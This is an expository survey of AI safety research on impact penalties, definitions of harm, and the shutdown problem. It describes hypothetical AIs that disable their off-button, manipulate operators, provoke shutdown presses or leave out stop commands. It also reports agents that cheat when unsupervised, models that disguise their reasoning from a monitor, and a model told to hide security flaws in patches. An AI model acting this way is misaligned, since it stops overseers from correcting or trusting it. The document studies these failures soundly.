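All of this depends on having the right diagram. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses influence diagrams to study how to get an AI to report what it knows, and it includes the diagram in the definition of the problem. For a real system, people have to work out where the arrows go. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) gives an algorithm that adds the utilities to a diagram automatically, but it needs a causal graph of the other variables to start from.

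Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, ask a language model to draw the diagram itself before it acts, and to revise it as it learns more. On a test of whether models will run harmful code, GPT-4o refused 47% of the time with this method, compared with 31% when its prompt only told it to put safety first. A program checks the model's diagram for loops and disconnected parts, but it can't check whether the arrows match the world. A rough diagram may be enough to make a model think about consequences, but it can't establish that a recommender has no incentive to change people's opinions, because a single missing arrow could reverse that conclusion.

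## The vase on the conveyor belt and measures of impact

A recommender that no longer has an incentive to change people's opinions may still change them by accident. One remedy is to penalize an AI for its side effects, but this requires deciding what to compare them with. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) shows how much this choice matters with the example of a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase will break when it reaches the end of the belt, and a robot earns a reward for taking it off. People want the robot to leave the vase somewhere safe. But under one natural way of penalizing side effects, the robot does better if it takes the vase off, collects the reward and then puts the vase back.

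### Three baselines

A baseline is the state or course of events against which we measure an AI's effects. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 2 for taking the vase off the belt and a penalty of 1 for each difference from the baseline. For simplicity, we count only whether the vase is intact or broken.

The most obvious baseline is the starting state, in which the vase is intact. With this baseline, a robot that leaves the vase safe receives no penalty and keeps its reward of 2. If it puts the vase back on the belt, the vase breaks and the penalty reduces the robot's total to 1.

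We could instead compare the outcome with a world in which the robot never acted. The vase breaks in that world, so a robot that saves it gets a penalty of 1 and ends up with 1. If it then puts the vase back on the belt, the outcome matches the baseline and the robot keeps the full 2. Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour offsetting.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced another baseline, stepwise inaction, which compares each action with doing nothing from that step on. When the robot takes the vase off the belt, it receives a penalty of 1 because the vase would otherwise have broken. From then on the vase will survive if the robot does nothing, so leaving it alone adds no penalty and the total is 1. Putting it back would break a vase that was otherwise safe, which adds another penalty of 1 and lowers the total to 0.

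| Baseline | Take the vase off and leave it safe | Take it off and put it back | Never touch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Robot never acted | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Robot does nothing from this step on | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is right only if we project the effects forward. Just after the robot puts the vase back, the vase is intact, as it would have been if the robot had done nothing. By the time it breaks, the robot is standing still, which is the same as doing nothing. If we compared only the immediate results of each step, both plans would earn 2. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare how events would unfold from each state if the robot did nothing more.

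The starting state seems to do best in the table, because the robot isn't penalized for saving the vase. But it has a drawback when other people are changing things. In another example from Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 2 for walking across the restaurant, and can take the dish off the belt on the way without losing any time. If it leaves the dish alone, the customer eats the sushi, which changes the starting state, so the robot gets only 1. If it takes the dish, the sushi stays uneaten and the robot gets 2. The other two baselines compare the outcome with what happens when the robot does nothing. In that case the customer eats the sushi, so the robot gets 2 for leaving the dish alone and 1 for taking it.

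### Counting what the robot can still do

Counting differences is easy when somebody has listed what counts as one. Both research teams wanted a measure that would work without such a list. Krakovna and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward at every step:

Total reward = task reward − β × d(s; s′)

Here s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far apart they are, and β is a weight. The weight should be large enough that the robot walks around a vase instead of through it, but small enough that it still breaks eggs when asked for an omelette.

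Earlier researchers had measured d by how hard it is to get back to the baseline. Once a robot has broken one vase, however, it can never get back, so it might as well break a hundred. Relative reachability avoids this by considering every state the robot might want to reach. Let R(s; x) be the reachability of state x from state s, which is 1 if the robot is already there, smaller the more steps it needs, and 0 if it can never get there. Then

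d(s; s′) = average over all states x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Suppose a room contains three vases, each intact or broken, and ignore how long anything takes. The room has eight possible states, all reachable while the three vases are intact. After the robot breaks one vase, it can reach only four, so d is 4/8 = 0.5. If it breaks all three, it can reach only one, so d is 7/8 = 0.875. The older measure would be 1 in both cases.

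Attainable utility preservation, the method of Turner and colleagues, replaces reachable states with achievable goals. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, which need not have anything to do with the robot's task. Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the robot could expect by the i-th function if it did a now and then pursued that reward as well as possible. The penalty is

Penalty(s, a) = sum over i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, do nothing)|

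and the robot maximises

R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / (sum over i of Q_i(s, do nothing))

where R is the task reward and λ is a weight. The division is there because the units of the auxiliary rewards are arbitrary.

Designers often specify the wrong reward and correct it later, but the correction comes too late if the robot has already smashed the equipment. Nobody knows in advance what the right reward is, but breaking a vase makes it harder to achieve any goal that requires the vase intact. A robot that stays able to pursue many goals will therefore probably stay able to pursue the right one.

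Relative reachability penalizes the robot only for losses, while attainable utility preservation also penalizes it for becoming more capable. Turner and colleagues chose to penalize gains because a robot that avoids shutdown keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost. Krakovna and colleagues point out that such a penalty can also discourage the robot from improving anything.

### The gridworld experiments

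Both teams tested their measures in gridworlds, simple simulations in which a robot moves between squares. Krakovna and colleagues trained a robot for 10,000 games with each combination of baseline and measure, tried eight values of β, and averaged the results over 20 runs. They scaled the scores so that 0 meant the unwanted behaviour and 1 the desired one.

On the sushi belt, a robot with no penalty scored 0.8. Relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 with the starting state as the baseline, because the robot took the sushi away, and close to 1 with the other two baselines. In the vase game, a robot with no penalty scored 0.98, but relative reachability with the never-acted baseline scored 0, because the robot put the vase back on the belt. A badly chosen baseline was therefore worse than no penalty. Only one version of relative reachability avoided putting the vase back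 with that baseline. It ignored how long things take and counted only losses, so taking the vase off the belt counted as reversible and carried no penalty for the robot to offset. All the measures did well in the vase game with the stepwise baseline.

A third game tested the measures themselves. The robot had to push a box out of its way, and the shortest route required pushing it into a corner, where it would be stuck permanently. The older measure scored 0 with every baseline, because pushing the box either way made the original position unreachable. Relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1.

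Turner and colleagues tested their method on five games, including versions of the vase and box games, using 30 randomly generated auxiliary reward functions. With λ set to 0.67, the full method produced the best outcome in all five. They then changed one design choice at a time. With the starting state as the baseline, the robot blocked a pallet on its way to somebody, and with the never-acted baseline it put the vase back on the belt. Relative reachability, which they tested with the never-acted baseline, passed three of the five games. They expected it to pass all five with their design choices, so the experiment is stronger evidence for their baseline than for measuring goals instead of states.

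Five random reward functions were enough to protect the box in the box game. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the abilities to pursue different goals rise and fall together, because otherwise it would take a huge number of random functions before one happened to protect the box.

Reaching the goal ended the game and any chance of earning auxiliary rewards, so the penalty for finishing was exactly the weight λ. The robot's net reward for finishing was 1 − λ, or 0.33 at the usual setting. When λ was above 1, the net reward was negative and the robot never finished.

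### Side effects in language-model agents

These methods have been hard to apply outside gridworlds. Computing relative reachability exactly requires comparing every pair of states, and the successful version of attainable utility preservation had a perfect model of its environment. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) still describes impact measures as limited to relatively simple environments, because advanced agents can't observe the full state of the world they act in.

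Side effects have become a practical problem. In *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), coding agents completed over 95.1% of their tasks on average, but only 37.0% without causing unintended harm. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models did something unauthorised, such as writing to the wrong person, in 15.2% of runs. The rate was 38.8% when the request was ambiguous and averaged 8.4% otherwise. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied such effects by testing finished language-model agents, whereas reinforcement learning work built the penalty into training.

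Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt Turner and colleagues' penalty to language models. They replace the Q_i with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller models, and penalize an action by the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious baseline action. The penalty's weight rises after each harmful choice and falls after each harmless one, which keeps the long-run rate of harm near a chosen target.

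The test used 300 real software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each problem, and about half the time the experimenters secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. A weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch ten times, and the least thorough patch served as the baseline.

| | Patches with a hidden flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |
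| Penalty, with a target of 5% flawed | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Always choose the baseline patch | 0% | 12.0% |

The penalty met its target almost exactly, but it removed most of the benefit of the better patches along with the flaws. The mathematical guarantee also assumes that the baseline action never does harm, which was true here because the experimenters never asked for a flaw in the least thorough patch. Overman and Bayati also used the method in text-based games that have no "do nothing" option, with the action that had the fewest ethical violations as the baseline. The penalty substantially reduced violations there too.

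### Which contrast should we use?

Every claim about a causal effect needs a contrast, and the baseline provides that contrast for a robot's behaviour. A good reason to reject the starting state as the baseline is that comparing the world before and after shows what changed, but not whether the robot caused the change. The customer would have eaten the sushi whatever the robot did, so the robot did not cause the sushi to disappear and should not be penalised for it. The starting state is a safe baseline only when nothing changes unless the robot changes it.

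The other two baselines are both proper causal contrasts. One replaces everything the robot does with doing nothing, and the other replaces only its latest action. Once the robot has put the vase back on the belt, its behaviour as a whole made no difference to whether the vase broke, but putting it back did break it. Both claims are true, and Pearl's and Woodward's theories give no reason to prefer either. The second is the better basis for a penalty because the vase was safe by then, and the robot only had to leave it alone.

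An agent choosing between actions by ordinary rewards needs no baseline, because it needs to know only how the actions' consequences differ. Chen, Wang and Li (2026) build a learning system on these differences in *Counterfactual Quotient Models*. Their system predicts how each action's consequences differ from the average over all the actions, and they show that a different reference point would leave the differences between actions unchanged. A penalty on the size of a change, however, does depend on the baseline. Suppose three actions would leave 0, 1 or 2 litres of water in a tank. Measured from an empty tank, their impacts are 0, 1 and 2, so the first action has the least impact. Measured from a tank with one litre in it, their impacts are 1, 0 and 1, so the second action has the least.

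Causal theory also gives no special status to doing nothing. Omissions can be causes, so a robot can do damage by standing still. Under the stepwise baseline, however, a robot never gets a penalty for doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues discuss a self-driving car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash. Measured against a crash, spilling the passenger's coffee carries no penalty. They suggest "keep following the road" as a better baseline, but say that such a baseline is hard to define for every task.

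In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025), Tong, Lu and colleagues show what can happen when an agent isn't penalized for inaction. They built gridworlds based on a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. In one gridworld, an agent with no penalty for side effects rescued the trapped person 98.7% of the time, but only because the vat was in its way. With the penalty, it almost always left the vat alone and rescued the person only 0.3% of the time. Tong and colleagues then added a reward based on how the agent itself would fare in the other person's position, and the rescue rate rose to 99.8%. With nobody in the vat, the same agent left it intact 99.2% of the time.

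"Doing nothing" is ambiguous. Suppose a hospital replaces its night nurse with a robot. If the robot stands still all night, nobody looks after the patients, but if the hospital had never bought the robot, the nurse would have looked after them. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses the second comparison, counting an AI as detrimental if people would have been better off without it.

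They add a second reference point because a robot that knocks over a vase is detrimental but hardly catastrophic. The second point is how much people would value a course of events unrelated to their preferences, such as a world arranged at random. If the world without the AI is worth 100 and the random world is worth 0, an outcome worth 99 has undone 1% of what makes the world good for people, and an outcome worth 10 has undone 90%.

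We can therefore use causal theory to rule out some baselines and work out exactly what the others measure, but choosing between those requires a judgement about what the AI ought to be doing. Some recent work makes that judgement explicit. In *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, Chen (2026) proposes insuring each action an AI agent takes. The premium is the risk of the action minus the risk of a safe default, which the contract must name in advance so that the agent's operator can't later pick whichever default gives the smallest premium. For sending an email, the default is to save a draft, and for deleting a database table, it is to log the proposed change. The tests in *Task Success Is Not Enough* also depend on this kind of judgement, because they compare what an agent did with what the user had authorised.

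### Whose abilities count?

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both measure an effect by what the robot could still bring about afterwards. This is an agency notion of impact, since the size of the impact depends on what an agent could use the world to do. But it is not an agency theory of causation, because the formulas need a model of what follows from each action. They therefore take causal relations for granted, as the definition of an instrumental control incentive does.

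That dependence can give odd results. Suppose a small robot knocks over a wardrobe that it can't lift. It can no longer reach any state in which the wardrobe is upright, so relative reachability treats the accident as permanent, even though the owner could stand the wardrobe up again in a few seconds. A much more capable robot that could make a perfect copy of any vase within a minute would receive almost no penalty for breaking one that was a family heirloom. On these measures, impact varies from agent to agent, much as causes do for Collingwood.

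Turner and colleagues look at the robot's abilities because they want it to remain useful once its designers have corrected its reward. Those abilities indicate fairly well what the designers can still get the robot to do, but less well what everyone else has lost. To measure that loss, it would be better to look at what the affected people could still achieve. The agent that imagined itself in the vat is a small step in that direction.

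*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extends attainable utility preservation to agents that can't see everything. The agent compares its beliefs about the world before and after it acts, and is penalized for any change in how well the auxiliary goals can be met. It therefore receives no penalty for damage it never suspects. In the single-step version, "inaction" is an imaginary action, unavailable to the agent, that leaves the world exactly as it is. On the sushi belt, where the world changes by itself, this baseline would penalize the robot when the customer eats the sushi, just as the starting-state baseline would.

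### Two definitions of harm

An impact penalty treats good and bad changes much alike, whereas a definition of harm counts only changes for the worse. On the counterfactual account, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a formula:

Harm = expected value of max(0, U(default action) − U(actual action))

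Here U is how well the person fares, and the default action is the baseline. Taking the maximum means that benefits to some people can't cancel harm to others.

The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%.

| | Survive | Survive only because of the treatment | Die only because of the treatment |
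|---|---|---|---|
| First treatment | 80% | 30% | 0% |
| Second treatment | 80% | 40% | 10% |

An AI that looked only at survival would be indifferent between them, but Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer the first. To give an AI the same preference, Richens and colleagues subtract a multiple of the harm from its utility.

A clinical trial couldn't produce the last two columns, because nobody can both treat a patient and leave the same patient untreated. A trial of either treatment would show 50% survival without it and 80% with it, which is compatible with any harm rate from 0 to 20%. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025), a later paper with nearly the same title, argues against the counterfactual definition and contrasts it with "interventionist harm", which compares how well the whole population does under each treatment. By that standard neither treatment is harmful.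 But doctors often know more than a trial's totals, for instance that a drug can stop the heart, and it would be strange to ignore this when choosing between the two. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the counterfactual idea and applies it to pairs of actions. Its harm rate is the proportion of people who do worse under the action that is better on average.

Anyone who audits an AI faces the same difficulty. Bellot and colleagues prove that we can't tell from an AI's behaviour alone how much harm it expects its decisions to do.

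Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) define harm causally in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*. An event harms someone if it causes an outcome worse for them than a default level of well-being. To decide whether the event caused the outcome, they ask what would have happened without it, but they may hold some other facts fixed at their actual values.

The two definitions disagree about one of their examples. A military drone must decide whether to bomb a camp that might belong to rebels or to refugees. It bombs the camp, which turns out to be the refugees', killing everyone there. The rebels, in a camp nearby, had been about to attack the refugees and would have killed them all. The refugees would have been no better off without the bombing, so the drone did them no harm by the formula of Richens and colleagues. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that the rebels never attacked. The refugees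 would then have lived without the bombing, so it caused their deaths and harmed them.

Woodward treats Suzy's and Billy's stones the same way, and the causal definition gives the more natural answer. Richens and colleagues have a more elaborate, path-dependent measure for complicated cases, so the objection applies only to their simple formula.

The causal definition still needs a default, and Beckers and colleagues accept that people may disagree about it. In one of their examples, an AI system that reads brain scans makes fewer mistakes overall than doctors, but it misses a tumour that a doctor would probably have found, and the patient dies. The family compares this outcome with what would have happened if a doctor had read the scan. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy, and that the only fair comparison is with outcomes possible under that policy. Both sides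 can agree on every causal fact and still disagree about whether the hospital harmed the patient.

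## The shutdown button and corrigibility

When a hospital finds that its brain-scan system is missing tumours, people can intervene on the AI by switching it off and fixing it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) examines whether people could still do this to an AI capable enough to stop them. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to stay on, because it will usually achieve less of that goal once it is off.

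Besides accepting correction, a corrigible AI in their sense should tend to repair safety measures that break, or at least report the damage, and any AI it builds should be corrigible too. To make the problem manageable, they studied one crude correction, a button that tells the AI to shut down. The shutdown problem is to find a utility function that meets five conditions:

1. The AI shuts down if someone presses the button.
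2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause a press.
4. It has an incentive to build other AI systems only if they obey the button too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal task.

### Paying the AI for a press

Suppose the AI's task is worth 10 to it and shutting down is worth 0. People will press the button with probability 0.5, and the AI can disable the button at a cost of 1:

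Leave the button alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5  
Disable the button: 10 − 1 = 9

So the AI disables the button. It has an instrumental control incentive on the press, as the recommender had on its users' opinions.

Stuart Armstrong proposed compensating the AI for the utility it loses when the button is pressed. If the AI receives 10 units of utility after a press, leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10, while disabling it is still worth 9. This method is called utility indifference, because the AI expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button.

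In this example, the reward for a button press has to be between 8 and 12. If it were 14, leaving the button alone would be worth 12, but the AI could get 13 by giving up 1 to make sure that somebody pressed it. Soares and colleagues warn that such an AI might do harm on purpose to provoke people into pressing the button. If the AI had to give up only 0.1 to disable or trigger the button, the reward would have to be between 9.8 and 10.2.

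With the right compensating utility, the AI has no reason to break the button, but also no reason to keep it working. Suppose a wire in the button is coming loose, and fixing it would reduce the AI's utility by 0.1. The AI gets 9.9 if it fixes the wire and 10 if it lets the wire fall off, because nobody can then interrupt the task. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists wanting to preserve the switch among the aims of this research, so the method fails by its own standard.

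A severe penalty for failing to shut down properly would not help. Soares and colleagues imagine an AI that writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that writing the command to stop the cranes when someone presses the button lowers the AI's utility by 0.1. Apart from that, no press is worth 10, and a shutdown is worth 0 if the cranes stop and −100 if they keep going. The utility added after a press must make it exactly as good as no press, so it is 10 if the cranes stop and 110 if they don't. A press is then worth 10 either way, and the AI gains 0.1 by leaving out the stop command. Soares and colleagues prove that the AI will leave it out however small the gain and however bad the runaway cranes. They see a conflict between their last two conditions, since an AI that behaves exactly as its task requires until somebody presses the button can't also put effort into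 preparing for a press.

### No press, or a button held up

The payment depends on what the task would have been worth without a press, and there are two ways to work that out. Suppose there may be a hazard, and people press the button exactly when they see it:

Hazard := yes with probability 0.2, otherwise no  
Press := Hazard  
Task := 10 if there is no hazard, −20 if there is one and the AI carries on

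If nobody presses, there is no hazard, so the task is worth 10. If an intervention holds the button up, the second equation becomes Press := no, and the hazard is as likely as before:

E(Task | no press) = 10  
E(Task | do(no press)) = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

The two figures differ because the hazard is a confounder.

Utility indifference, as Soares and colleagues define it, uses 10. Until somebody presses the button, the AI acts as if it were certain that nobody will, which here means acting as if there were no hazard. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes an alternative called causal indifference, which uses 4. The AI maximises the sum of the value of its task with the button held up and the value of its shutdown behaviour with the button held down.

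Both figures can lead to bad decisions. Suppose the AI could buy a guard that makes the hazard harmless, so that nobody would need to press the button. Without the guard, an AI that obeys the button actually gets 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 on average.

| | No guard | Guard costing 1 | Guard costing 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value given no press | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Value with the button held up | 4 | 9 | 7 |
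| Actual value if the AI obeys the button | 8 | 9 | 7 |

The guard is worth buying for 1 but not for 3. The AI would refuse it in both cases under utility indifference and buy it in both cases under causal indifference.

Conditioning on there being no press also encourages the AI to have its button pressed whenever it is unlucky. In an example from Soares and colleagues, the AI gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so just watching the coin has an expected utility of 5. Suppose the AI can build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. "No press" would then imply heads, so the expected utility given no press would be 10, and the utility added to compensate for a press would make a press worth 10 as well. The AI therefore builds the arm, although the arm has no effect on the coin. An AI that couldn't reach its own button might instead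 do something destructive whenever it was unlucky, so that people would press the button.

Soares and colleagues compare this to evidential decision theory, under which people should take one box in Newcomb's problem, and suggest that counterfactual reasoning might fix it. Causal indifference fixes it because, with the button held up, the coin lands heads half the time whether or not there is an arm, so the arm is useless. Causal indifference also works in the crane example because, with the button held down, leaving out the stop command lowers utility by 100 and no compensation cancels the loss.

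This approach has other faults, which Jessica Taylor described in a 2016 post, *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*. Taylor imagines hidden machinery that carries out the intervention. Very rarely, one mechanism jams the button, and equally rarely, another presses it. Otherwise people decide whether to press it. Only the rare cases count towards the AI's utility, but the AI can't tell when it is in one, so it has to behave the same way in every case. It has no reason to push the button or protect it, because pushing makes no difference in the cases that count.

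But the AI now acts as if the button's position had nothing to do with what people want, so it will accept bad bets, such as the guard at a price of 3. The jammed button causes a worse problem, because some people who press it will find that nothing happens and try something more drastic, such as bombing the AI. The AI does better if it prevents this, perhaps by manipulating people in advance. Taylor thought it would be better to avoid such counterfactuals, but was unsure whether any version of indifference could do so.

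### Foreseeing and influencing a press

If a coin toss decided whether somebody pressed the button, the hazard would have probability 0.2 whether or not anyone pressed, so the task would be worth 4 on either calculation. The press would also satisfy Woodward's condition that an intervention be independent of the outcome's other causes. But people press the button to stop something from going wrong, so a useful press has to depend on the hazard. An AI that knows this can predict a press from the hazard and infer the hazard from a press.

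The AI may also be able to influence whether people press the button. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call an event riggable if its probability depends on what the AI does. In their example, a robot at a concert hands out wristbands to people who are old enough to drink, and later earns a reward for serving drinks to anyone wearing one, so it gives everybody a wristband. An AI with a shutdown button could similarly reassure people or hide the hazard from them. Whether they press the button would then depend partly on the AI, so the press would no longer come from outside the system that the AI controls.

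One of Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedies is to reward the robot according to whether a customer would have had a wristband under a default policy of checking everyone's ID. They point out that this approach doesn't suit cases where people want actual control. With a shutdown button, the AI would respond to what people would have done under the default policy, so it would ignore a press that they made only because of its real behaviour.

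Causal indifference treats the button press as if it came from outside. Setting the button by intervention deletes the arrow from the AI to the button, which removes the AI's incentive to influence the button. But it also deletes the arrow from people to the button, so the AI has no reason to keep people informed or to make sure they can reach the button.

Carey and Everitt give an example in which both kinds of indifference fail. An operator wants the AI to shut down half the time and, unless the AI has manipulated them, asks it to shut down exactly when they want it to. Manipulating the operator helps the AI slightly with its task. Under either method, the AI manipulates the operator and then obeys their instructions. The operator's average payoff is −1/4, whereas an immediate shutdown would have given them 0.

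### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt therefore define human control by the AI's behavior and its consequences rather than by the AI's incentives. They imagine a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It can influence whether a user asks it to stop, and if the user asks, it might open a new chat window and carry on. An AI is *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions.

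The first, obedience, is that P(shutdown | do(request)) = 1. The do-operator means that the condition covers what the AI would do if someone asked it to stop, even if nobody ever does, for example because users find it too charming. Shutdown must also include any other systems the AI has set up.

A user is vigilant if they request a shutdown whenever, given what they know, they would expect to do better with the AI off. The AI must ensure that its user is vigilant, which rules out deceiving them into letting it continue.

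An AI is cautious if shutting it down would leave the user, on average, no worse off than a neutral level, which Carey and Everitt set at zero. Without this condition, the AI could make itself so indispensable that even a well-informed user wouldn't dare to stop it.

Together these conditions guarantee that the AI does the user no harm on average. Whenever carrying on would be worse than stopping, the user asks the AI to stop, and it does. The user therefore does at least as well as if the AI always shut down, and caution ensures that always shutting down is worth at least zero.

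An AI might instead work out for itself when to shut down. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what they ask, yet still shuts down exactly when the user would really want it to. But if the user had wanted the chatbot to do as they said, it would have done the wrong thing every time. Carey and Everitt prove that an AI is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if users with different values and behaviour would still do at least as well as under a shutdown, provided the differences don't undermine their vigilance. To test this, one replaces the equations for the user's preferences and requests and keeps the AI's policy fixed.

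The definition still permits some manipulation. An AI that cured cancer could also manipulate people into giving it more computing power, as long as they were better off overall with it running. Vigilance and caution also depend on what is actually good for the user. Carey and Everitt offer an algorithm that imposes the three conditions as constraints, but they concede that designers who could write down the user's true utility function would have much less need for instructions. The definition is more useful as a standard for judging other methods than as a method itself.

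### Overriding an AI's actions

People can also correct an AI by replacing its action with another, as when a driving instructor grabs the wheel. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies what different reinforcement learning algorithms learn when a supervisor does this during training.

Three of the algorithms estimate how good an action is by adding its immediate reward to the value of the state it leads to, but they value that state differently. Q-learning uses the best action available there, even if the supervisor would override it. Virtual Sarsa uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that actually took place, including any override. The fourth method, an evolution strategy, tries out whole policies and favours the ones that earn the most reward, without estimating how good each action is.

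In the button example, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa would in effect compare 10 with 9 and leave the button alone, while empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy would compare 5 with 9 and disable it. Langlois and Everitt found the same pattern in a gridworld with an off switch. They also prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa need no compensation to learn whatever would be best if nobody ever overrode the agent, as long as the agent tries every action in every state often enough.

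Agents that ignore overrides also ignore damage to themselves. In a second gridworld, drinking some whisky earned a small reward but made many of the agent's later steps random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa learned to drink it, because they treat the random steps like any other override. The other two algorithms learned to avoid it. Designers can get the right behaviour in both gridworlds by choosing what to record as the agent's action. If they record the step that the drunken agent intended, the randomness becomes part of how the world responds, and Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky.

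In a third experiment, agents could do a task either for real or in a simulation, and cheating gave more reward than honest work in both. If an agent chose the real task, a supervisor first simulated its policy and stopped it if it cheated in the simulation. In all 100 training runs, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose the real task, tried to cheat, and failed. Empirical Sarsa learned to cheat in the simulation, where nobody intervened. The evolution strategy learned to behave honestly in the simulation and cheat for real, which gave the most reward. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents that kept failing are preferable because they make it obvious to the supervisor that the reward is wrong.

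### Free refusals and ranked rewards

Several recent proposals try to meet the conditions of Soares and colleagues more fully. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, gives the AI a free way to refuse shutdown and then rewards it for not using it. With each action, the AI also chooses whether to accept or refuse any request that arrives. Its reward is the value the action would have if it refused, plus a small bonus if it accepts. It receives this reward as soon as it chooses, and cares about nothing later. With a bonus of 0.1, the button example becomes:

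| | Refuse requests | Accept requests |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 10.1 |
| Disable the button | 9 | 9.1 |

The AI leaves the button alone and accepts requests. Hudson proves that the method works for nearly any goal and tests it in gridworlds. In an experiment, including the idea in the prompt made language models much less likely to disguise their reasoning to keep a monitor from catching them and shutting them down.

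This proposal needs a causal notion, because "the value if it refused" has to mean the effect of refusing. If the AI had mostly refused requests when there was no hazard, it would overestimate the value of refusing from its records. In the hazard example, refusing would lead to a value of 4, the same as holding the button up, so the AI would also give up 3 in value for the guard. For cases where the original goal sometimes favours accepting, Hudson suggests using the higher of the values for accepting and refusing. Without the guard, that value is 8, so the AI would correctly decline to give up 3 for the guard.

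Nayebi replaces the single reward with five, in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, limiting impact and doing the task. The weights ensure that success at the task can never make up for failing to defer. Nayebi proves that no single reward of the usual kind can meet all five conditions in every environment that contains an off switch, a way to tamper with rewards, and disasters that the reward wrongly scores as good.

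The AI needs no causal reasoning to earn the reward for deferring, since it gains a point for waiting for permission and loses one for acting without it. It does need causal reasoning for the switch reward, because it has to predict whether a press would shut it down. In the single-step version, the switch reward penalises any change in whether the switch works. An AI would therefore have a reason to fix a loose wire before it fell off, but would be penalised for reconnecting it afterwards. Soares and colleagues, by contrast, wanted corrigible AIs to repair broken safety measures.

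Soares and colleagues were also sceptical of adding penalties to an AI that still has an incentive to avoid correction, because it will look for loopholes in them. Nayebi's ranking keeps the task reward from outweighing the safety rewards, but an AI could still exploit mistakes in how it has learned to recognise deference or truth.

### Proposals without interventions

Other designs don't mention interventions. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) suggests making shutdown the AI's goal, which requires only that the AI can choose means to an end. An AI that escaped human control would then switch itself off. This deliberately violates the condition that an AI should not want to cause the shutdown button to be pressed, and it revives the worry that the AI would provoke people into pressing it. Goldstein and Robinson argue that this problem is not so serious, and that an AI with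 access to its own off-button would push it.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes an AI that has preferences only between courses of events of the same length, and so has no reason to give anything up to keep running longer. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that this makes the AI less useful. In a gridworld where pressing a button extends the game from two steps to five, an ordinary agent presses it to collect more coins. Thornley's agent presses it only half the time, however many coins it could collect in the extra steps.

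Thorstad compares this agent to a tax dodger who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail, they will be better off not paying. Both treat an outcome as fixed even though their choice affects it. So although Thornley's definition refers only to preferences, it has much the same result as deleting the arrow from the AI's choice to the length of its life.

Thorstad also questions how hard the problem is. Thornley proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that prefers what would happen if the button were not pressed will try to prevent it from being pressed. Thorstad responds with the example of a dog that has picked up something disgusting. The dog prefers eating the thing to dropping it, but that preference reverses once its owner says "drop it". A request could change an AI's preferences in the same way, either because the AI cares about respecting requests or because it takes them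 as evidence of danger.

An AI can treat a request as evidence just by conditioning on it. In the hazard example, an AI that sees the button pressed infers that carrying on is worth −20, so it prefers to shut down. But *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey 2017) showed that this incentive can disappear if designers misspecify what the AI might value. If none of the utility functions that the AI considers possible treats the hazard as bad, seeing the press doesn't change its estimate that carrying on is worth 10. People most need the button in this situation. Although Thorstad is right that Thornley's theorem doesn't show that AIs would ignore an urgent warning of catastrophe, the argument from evidence can't show that they would heed one, because it assumes that their goals are roughly right.

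Training might also produce corrigible AIs without any special utility function. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Paul Christiano's argument that rewarding deference may make corrigibility self-correcting. It also cites the opposing worry that training will produce AIs that guard their goals, and says that no result has settled the question.

### Do current models stop when asked?

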